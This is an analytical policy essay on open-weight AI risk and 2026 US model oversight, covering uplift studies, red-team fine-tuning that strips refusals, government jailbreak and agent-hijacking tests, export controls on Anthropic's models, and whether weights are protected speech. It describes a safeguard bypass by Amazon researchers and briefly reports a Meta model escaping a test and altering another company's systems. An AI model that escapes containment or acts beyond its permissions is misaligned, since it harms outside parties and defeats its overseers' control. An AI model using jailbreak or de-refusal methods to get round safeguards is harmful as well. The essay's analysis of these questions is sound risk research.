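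So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, they would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The trial also measured what a capable model adds to internet access, not what downloadable weights add to a hosted model, because all the models were closed and their developers had switched off the safety classifiers. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and its supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models are now old. The most capable general model in the trial was probably GPT-5, which became available partway through, and by January 2026 anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scores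 almost as high on Epoch AI's general index. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

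On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered version of gpt-oss-120b beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528. A version altered for hacking also scored below o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

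Retraining gpt-oss as an attacker might is a much better test than counting refusals, because it examines the model an attacker could make as well as the one the developer releases. It also applies the idea of marginal risk directly. The researchers did not retrain the rival models in the same way, so they may have overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to publish, and it used benchmarks rather than laboratory work. Its conclusion covers only the attack methods of 2025, while the weights will still be available to people with better methods.

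Few developers publish anything comparable. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Much of the public evidence on the strongest open-weight models therefore comes from governments and competitors.

### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker to divert them from their task, which is mainly a danger to the people using the agents.

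These figures don't show that openness makes a model less secure. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has public weights, and according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, it resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The comparison was partly political. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

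CAISI has since tested stronger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it rated the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. The think tank CNAS (2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and calls the models' safeguards consistently weak. The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than American ones. The Next Web reported that SaferAI, a non-profit, saw no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks. The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference, since a request to exploit a flaw looks like ordinary security work if nobody mentions a victim.

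CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards only by rewording requests. People with the weights can remove refusals, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Refusal rates show what a casual user would get, but the model's capabilities matter more when assessing the risk from a determined attacker.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 measured this more directly. K3 completed about half of the 32-step attack on the simulated company network on average, and finished it once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two strongest closed models finished six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, with no one defending it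 and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In late September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could fully automate attacks on software flaws at a level similar to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kimi K3 had largely lacked this skill two months earlier. In Anthropic's own test on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos 6 percent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was campaigning for regulation, but CAISI had reached a similar view. These results cover only one kind of hacking, and Epoch's broader measure still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

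Criminals use open-weight models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence of misuse but not of marginal risk, because the hackers might have managed with another tool.

People misuse closed models too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. The developer of an open-weight model would normally never learn of similar use, so counts of known incidents will tend to understate misuse of open models relative to closed ones. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of a large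 catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe.

### Do safeguards survive retraining?

Deliberate attempts to remove a model's refusals generally succeed. OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Anthropic reported much the same for an altered GLM-5.3, though the published version had refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. Safeguards also did little to hinder UK AISI's hacking tests of recent open-weight models.

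Some researchers have looked for ways to retrain a model without damaging its refusals, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites one such method from 2025. These methods could help a company adapt a model safely, but someone who wants to remove the refusals can use a different method.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest, so the halving had made little difference. They took this as a hint that attackers might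 not gain much by training the model on more biology text. But halving some collections is a mild measure, and the experiment doesn't show what removing nearly all of the relevant material would do, or how quickly someone could then teach the model what was missing.

It is harder to remove the danger and keep the benefit with hacking, because finding a flaw to attack takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. Chinese developers are trying anyway. Tencent cut back the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Ding and Anderson reported. Users who have the weights can try to train those abilities back in, so a regulator would want to know how much that costs before accepting the reduction as a safeguard.

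### What users gain

A group of technology companies published the main defence of open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026, while Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Its more than 200 listed signatories are companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It concedes that published weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse altered versions, but it opposes prohibition.

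The signatories argue, in part, that published weights lower prices. Any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, so sellers compete and the price falls towards the cost of the computing. A business can then use a cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. The signatories add that customers who hold the weights are not tied to one supplier, can adapt a model to their own needs, and can run it on their own machines. Kapoor and colleagues give healthcare and finance as fields where running a model locally matters, because users need not send confidential records to an AI company.

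Outside researchers need weights for some kinds of work on security and on how models function internally. Others can repeat their experiments only if the model stays available, and closed developers regularly retire their models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Some research also requires the training data, such as tracing a model's biases to their source.

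Smaller companies had made their own case two days before the July letter. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that denying American start-ups access to foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence". According to an article for the Atlantic Council, they cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models to power their products. The respondents came from the group's own network, so they do not represent American business as a whole. The figure also does not measure how much a founder would lose by switching to a closed model.

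Other figures show how widely developers build on Alibaba's Qwen. According to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, 2.6 times as many models were derived from Qwen as from all of Meta's models. Qwen's share of newly adapted open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which takes the figures from a report by ATOM. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45 percent of the weekly text in April 2026, while Chinese open-weight models had handled 1.2 percent in late 2024. OpenRouter's users chose a service for switching between models, so they are probably more willing than most developers to try cheap ones.

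This evidence shows that open weights are popular, but it doesn't directly show what would be lost by restricting them. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open-source software and open science.

The test that Kapoor and colleagues apply to risk also applies to benefits. If one more frontier model stays closed, users lose only what it would have added to the open models they already have. That loss could be substantial for start-ups that rely on a steady supply of better models, but it would be close to zero for the many people who download models with under a billion parameters.

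Published weights also pose risks to users, because having the weights doesn't let a company check what a model learned or whether someone hid unwanted behaviour in it. Sequoia Capital, which is keen on open models, considers this risk unacceptable in defence and critical infrastructure. The Manhattan Institute notes that nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese model contains a backdoor planted by the state.

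### Does openness favour defenders?

The July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents that month, its staff first asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to GLM-5.2, which they could run on the company's own servers.

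This shows that safeguards can do harm when they cannot distinguish defenders from attackers. But it is only one case, and publishing weights isn't the only remedy. A closed developer could give vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic has done with Mythos for selected organisations, though a team responding to an attack may not have time to apply for access.

In computer security, defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems and being able to search for flaws before releasing software. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, and a fix doesn't help until people install it. Publishing a new capability gives it to both sides on the same day. Anthropic's Project Glasswing instead gives defenders a capable model first, so that they can repair software before others get similar tools. If that works, even a few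 months' delay between a closed model and an open equivalent has some value. After that, wider access could help the many defenders left out of a programme for selected organisations.

In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei gave the example of biology, where he feared that attackers could move much faster than defenders. He compared the defenders' task to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Companies can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and injected into people one at a time.

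Amodei described the companies as claiming that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more. But the companies had written, more cautiously, that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and their concrete examples concerned computer security. The two sides were largely discussing different dangers, so both could be right.

Amodei's argument depends on a model being able to take someone quickly from instructions to a working weapon. The laboratory trial doesn't support this for beginners using mid-2025 models, since most of them failed at much simpler tasks with good equipment. But he was talking about more capable models, and possibly about more skilled people. If such a model existed, the defenders' slow response would be a strong reason not to publish it, and finding out after publication would be too late. The same reasoning doesn't justify withholding a model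 whose only unusual skill is finding software flaws. Testers should therefore judge biology and hacking separately instead of looking for one answer about openness.

### Do closed laboratories want rules that protect their business?

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say that scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have an incentive to warn about open models because they sell access to their own, and every good free model puts pressure on their prices. Large companies can also afford testing and paperwork that might put a start-up out of business.

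An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI had not explained how openness would work within that framework. The company publishes weights and is listed as a signatory of the July letter, so it is a poor example of a laboratory united with Anthropic against open models.

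Anthropic did not sign. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. He also spoke favourably of exempting start-ups and universities with less capable models from the mandatory tests he proposed. In Massachusetts, Anthropic had endorsed a version of a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI backed a version without those provisions. A company interested only in hampering its rivals would have little reason to ask for stricter rules that would also apply to its own models.

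That is evidence about Anthropic's motives, but the critics are also concerned about effects. A test that assumes users will strip out an open model's safeguards would benefit closed laboratories even if they had proposed it in good faith. Whether such a test is justified depends on whether the extra risk is real, and we can't determine that by investigating who benefits from the test.

Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs these models, cloud companies rent it out, and start-ups want cheap models to build on. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led a campaign for open models that summer, which seems to have helped keep those models out of the government's voluntary safety reviews, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). This is a stronger candidate for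 regulatory capture in 2026 than anything Anthropic obtained.

MacCarthy calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a misconfigured test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and he thought it made no sense to exempt 1.2 from the tests required for 1.1 just because its weights would be public.

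## What happened when the United States required permission in 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. Both companies' models were closed. When officials finished a scheme for reviewing such models more regularly, they left out open-weight models, the exemption that MacCarthy criticises.

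### A voluntary scheme

The administration had been working on a way to review frontier models since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that officials pulled a draft order on 21 May, after President Trump reportedly objected that it would hamper American companies competing with Chinese models. The draft would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release.

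On 2 June, Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help officials choose those partners. The order doesn't mention tests for biological weapons, the danger that worries Amodei most about published weights.

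The same section of the order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. That wording covers published weights as well as hosted services. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and elsewhere the order leaves government departments' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department already had the power to control exports.

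### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted security partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence before Anthropic transferred either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

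The restriction also covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed online.

Lutnick did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic gave its account at the end of the month, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

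If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and the administration gave a different account. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond to them seriously. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have been right that the flaw was minor and still have handled the complaint badly.

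Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for an approved list of organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

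The withdrawal of the licence requirement came with conditions. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the promises Lutnick relied on: Anthropic would look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

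### OpenAI waits for approval

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company thought it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20.

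OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and developers. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. But Anthropic's best models had by then been unavailable for almost two weeks, so OpenAI's executives had good reason to think refusing would hurt the company.

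### Is this licensing?

In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee takes the request to OpenAI as evidence that the government was not merely singling out Anthropic. Adam Conner argues at greater length, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the administration was acting as a licensing authority because it set the standard a model had to meet, chose who could use it early and decided when the public could have it. Congress had passed no law giving the administration that authority.

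Lutnick's wording supports this argument. When he announced Fable 5's return, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

The administration responds that its framework is voluntary and that Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. Officials presented the June controls as a response to a specific risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

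At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's order, according to S&P Global (2026). His reply is close to what Conner was alleging, because a company that comes forward to avoid an export control isn't volunteering in the usual sense.

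Still, the label fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Anthropic faced a licence requirement that applied only to foreign users, but it couldn't separate them from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. OpenAI received only a request, and because it complied, nobody found out what the government would have done if it had refused.

Conner worries about the discretion officials have. With no public rules, they could let one party's national committee have an advanced model before an election and keep it from the other's, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Some of the bills introduced that summer would do roughly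 this.

### Why the framework left out open-weight models

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that the framework would exempt open-weight models from government testing, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The sources' account centred on Chinese models, but MacCarthy understands the exemption to cover American ones as well.

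Cairncross came closest to giving a public reason for the exemption when he told a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role". Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other technology executives had also been defending open-weight models. Some officials had considered restricting these models, so the exemption also settled an argument inside the government, at least for a while.

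There is also a practical case for the exemption. Moonshot and Z.ai have little reason to give the American government an unreleased model, and CAISI can download the weights without asking once they are public, so inviting these companies to take part would probably have achieved nothing. This argument doesn't apply to American publishers such as Nvidia and Meta, which could submit a model before publishing it as easily as OpenAI can.

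How much the exemption matters depends on whether the framework is voluntary in practice. The exemption spared developers of open-weight models very little if they could have declined to take part without consequence, but a lot if declining could bring a letter like the one Anthropic received. The summer's campaign to keep open models out of the reviews suggests that the companies behind it expected pressure to participate.

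The decision was a defeat for Amodei. Oddly, it exempted models that nobody can switch off, after the government had intervened against models that their developers could switch off within hours. British and American testers had examined Kimi K3 in July before Moonshot published its weights, but they had no power to stop publication.

In July, officials could have defended the difference by pointing out that K3 was much less capable than the best American models. That defence was much weaker by late September, when CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 could automate attacks on software flaws about as well as Claude Mythos. CAISI's tests help American defenders understand what they are facing, but publication does not depend on them.

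### If Anthropic had published the weights

If Anthropic had put Fable 5's weights on Hugging Face on 9 June, it could not have recalled the downloaded copies when Lutnick's letter arrived three days later.

The settlement would have been impossible as well. The new classifier is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model and sends blocked ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone running a private copy would not have had to install the classifier. An approved list of organisations would have been meaningless, and Anthropic could not have reported malicious use as promised because it would not have seen any.

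These remedies let the government act on little evidence because it could reverse its decision. It could stop access first, investigate, restore Mythos 5 to some organisations, and then lift the controls while keeping the right to reimpose them. A licence to publish, by contrast, is final in practice, so a careful official would probably want more evidence and take longer. The eighteen days that Fable 5 spent under export controls are therefore a poor guide to how long a publication licence would take.

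The June interruption also provides little evidence about whether a publication licence would reduce harm. Attackers lost access to a hosted model that already had strict safeguards, and Anthropic's tests indicated that they could use several other models to do what Amazon's researchers had done. The interruption was too short to show whether customers would move permanently to foreign open-weight models.

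### Criteria and appeal

The events show how an American authority behaved when it had the power to block models and few rules for using it. It acted quickly. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something. Kessler said that these letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications get from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that nobody had carried out such a review here.

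The standard was much less clear. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The signatories included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. The four members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before sending its letter, and what would persuade it to restore access. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability but faced no restriction.

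Open-weight models pose the hardest question for any future regime. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. The June standard would rule out publishing almost any open-weight model with worrying underlying abilities, because users can often remove such a model's refusals.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a more graduated standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The first score is a version of marginal risk and would have counted heavily in Fable 5's favour. But the scheme is meant for hosted models, whose developers can respond to a bad score by changing their safeguards.

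Lutnick explained in his letter how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, with video meetings and a visit by its technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the suit challenged the department's legal authority, among other things. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after it was filed. A company with fewer lawyers and worse access to officials than Anthropic might have waited much longer.

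### Customers abroad

The licence requirement in the June letter applied equally to allies and adversaries. A British hospital and a Chinese military contractor needed the same licence, although one of the rules Lutnick invoked concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Axios reported that losing the two models set back allied countries' cyber defences. More than 100 security researchers objected that the shutdown was hindering legitimate defensive work, Baran reported.

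Mythos 5 first returned on 26 June, to a set of organisations in the United States that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the other partners in its security programme, including those abroad. A foreign company that builds its defences on a hosted American model now knows that the US government can cut off its access in an evening. It can't lose a model it has already downloaded, so it has a reason besides price to prefer open weights.

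### Autumn 2026

The framework stayed secret. By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The large companies had read the rules, while officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers may be exempt, but they can't check the terms of the exemption or tell when it might end. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still not public and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

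National security explains only part of this secrecy. Trump's order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, with good reason, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them. But the order does not require officials to hide who must be tested, how long testing takes or who decides.

On 4 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the government's AI task force, said that "in the next week or two" the task force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He wanted to build public confidence before Congress wrote a law that "could kill the industry".

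The administration has been working on a separate accord with AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, but none of the commitments the White House announced concerns publication.

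## Can a government lawfully stop publication, or keep foreign weights out?

The June controls applied to models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. If the US government tried to stop a company from publishing weights, the company would probably argue in court that publishing them is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, which are rules or orders that stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. If weights count as speech, banning their publication or requiring a licence for it would be a prior restraint.

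Courts would probably judge a ban more harshly than a licensing scheme. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that courts presume an outright ban on publishing private speech is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient with licensing for AI models, because its procedures can protect developers from arbitrary decisions.

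The strict test is hard to meet once similar information is available elsewhere. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A developer facing a ban today could similarly argue that foreign open-weight models are already available.

### The cases on publishing code

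In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. They also objected that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion.

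The ruling is weaker than its reputation suggests. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the dispute ended before they could decide. The original panel also took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Mark and Scher read this as a refusal to protect object code, which goes further than the panel did.

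Other appeals courts accepted part of the argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but that courts should also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It still upheld an order against posting the program online, because the order targeted the program's function and affected speech only incidentally.

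The latest dispute is over files, published by Defense Distributed, that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone except licensed gun manufacturers, and the company sued (*Is Code Protected Speech?*). On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns*, 2026). The company lost because it had not given the court enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

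In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". For now, an AI company suing in New Jersey or Pennsylvania would have to explain what its weights express and to whom, which is harder than explaining what they do.

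### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that model weights generally are not speech under the First Amendment. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but they use weights to make a computer do something. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program for a toy model, but even an expert can't tell what billions of weights mean by reading the numbers. He also borrows an objection to *Junger* from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, which is that everything conveys information about itself. You can learn how padlocks work by taking one apart, for example. If that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover almost everything people make or do.

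Rozenshtein developed the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a defence of California's SB 1047. They argue that a safety law restricts weights because of what people can do with them, and that the developer usually isn't using the weights to convey a particular message. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. Salib (2024) makes the related argument that a model's answers don't express the views of its developer or of the person asking, because the system is designed to output almost anything.

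The lawyer Michel Paradis takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He compares weights to a digital photograph, which is also a list of numbers that nobody can read without software. A language model is built from other people's speech, and its developer decides which texts to include and how much influence to give them. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can be expressive even when an algorithm does the compiling.

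The photograph comparison is a good answer to the claim that weights can't be speech because they are unreadable, but a weaker answer to the argument about function. A photograph shows the picture its maker chose, while the same weights can be used to write a poem or attack a hospital's network, and a publication rule would target the attack. Paradis's argument would be much stronger against a law that told developers which political opinions a model may express. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. For a rule based on hacking ability, the argument against full protection looks stronger, and the Third Circuit's reasoning in the gun case supports it.

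Even so, a university group that publishes weights with a paper, so that other researchers can check its results, would have a better claim than a company releasing a product, because its case is closer to Bernstein. Rozenshtein also accepts that a rule could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. A publication ban would usually leave people free to use the hosted version. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train and run models, so a ban would probably have to exempt papers and training code too. A rival could therefore still learn much about how the developer built the model.

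Whether model weights count as speech determines how much the government has to prove. If they are fully protected speech, a restriction must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Paradis notes that national-security laws sometimes survive even this test. If a court sees weights as a mixture of speech and function, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and be no broader than that interest requires. If weights are not speech at all, the government needs little more than a rational reason.

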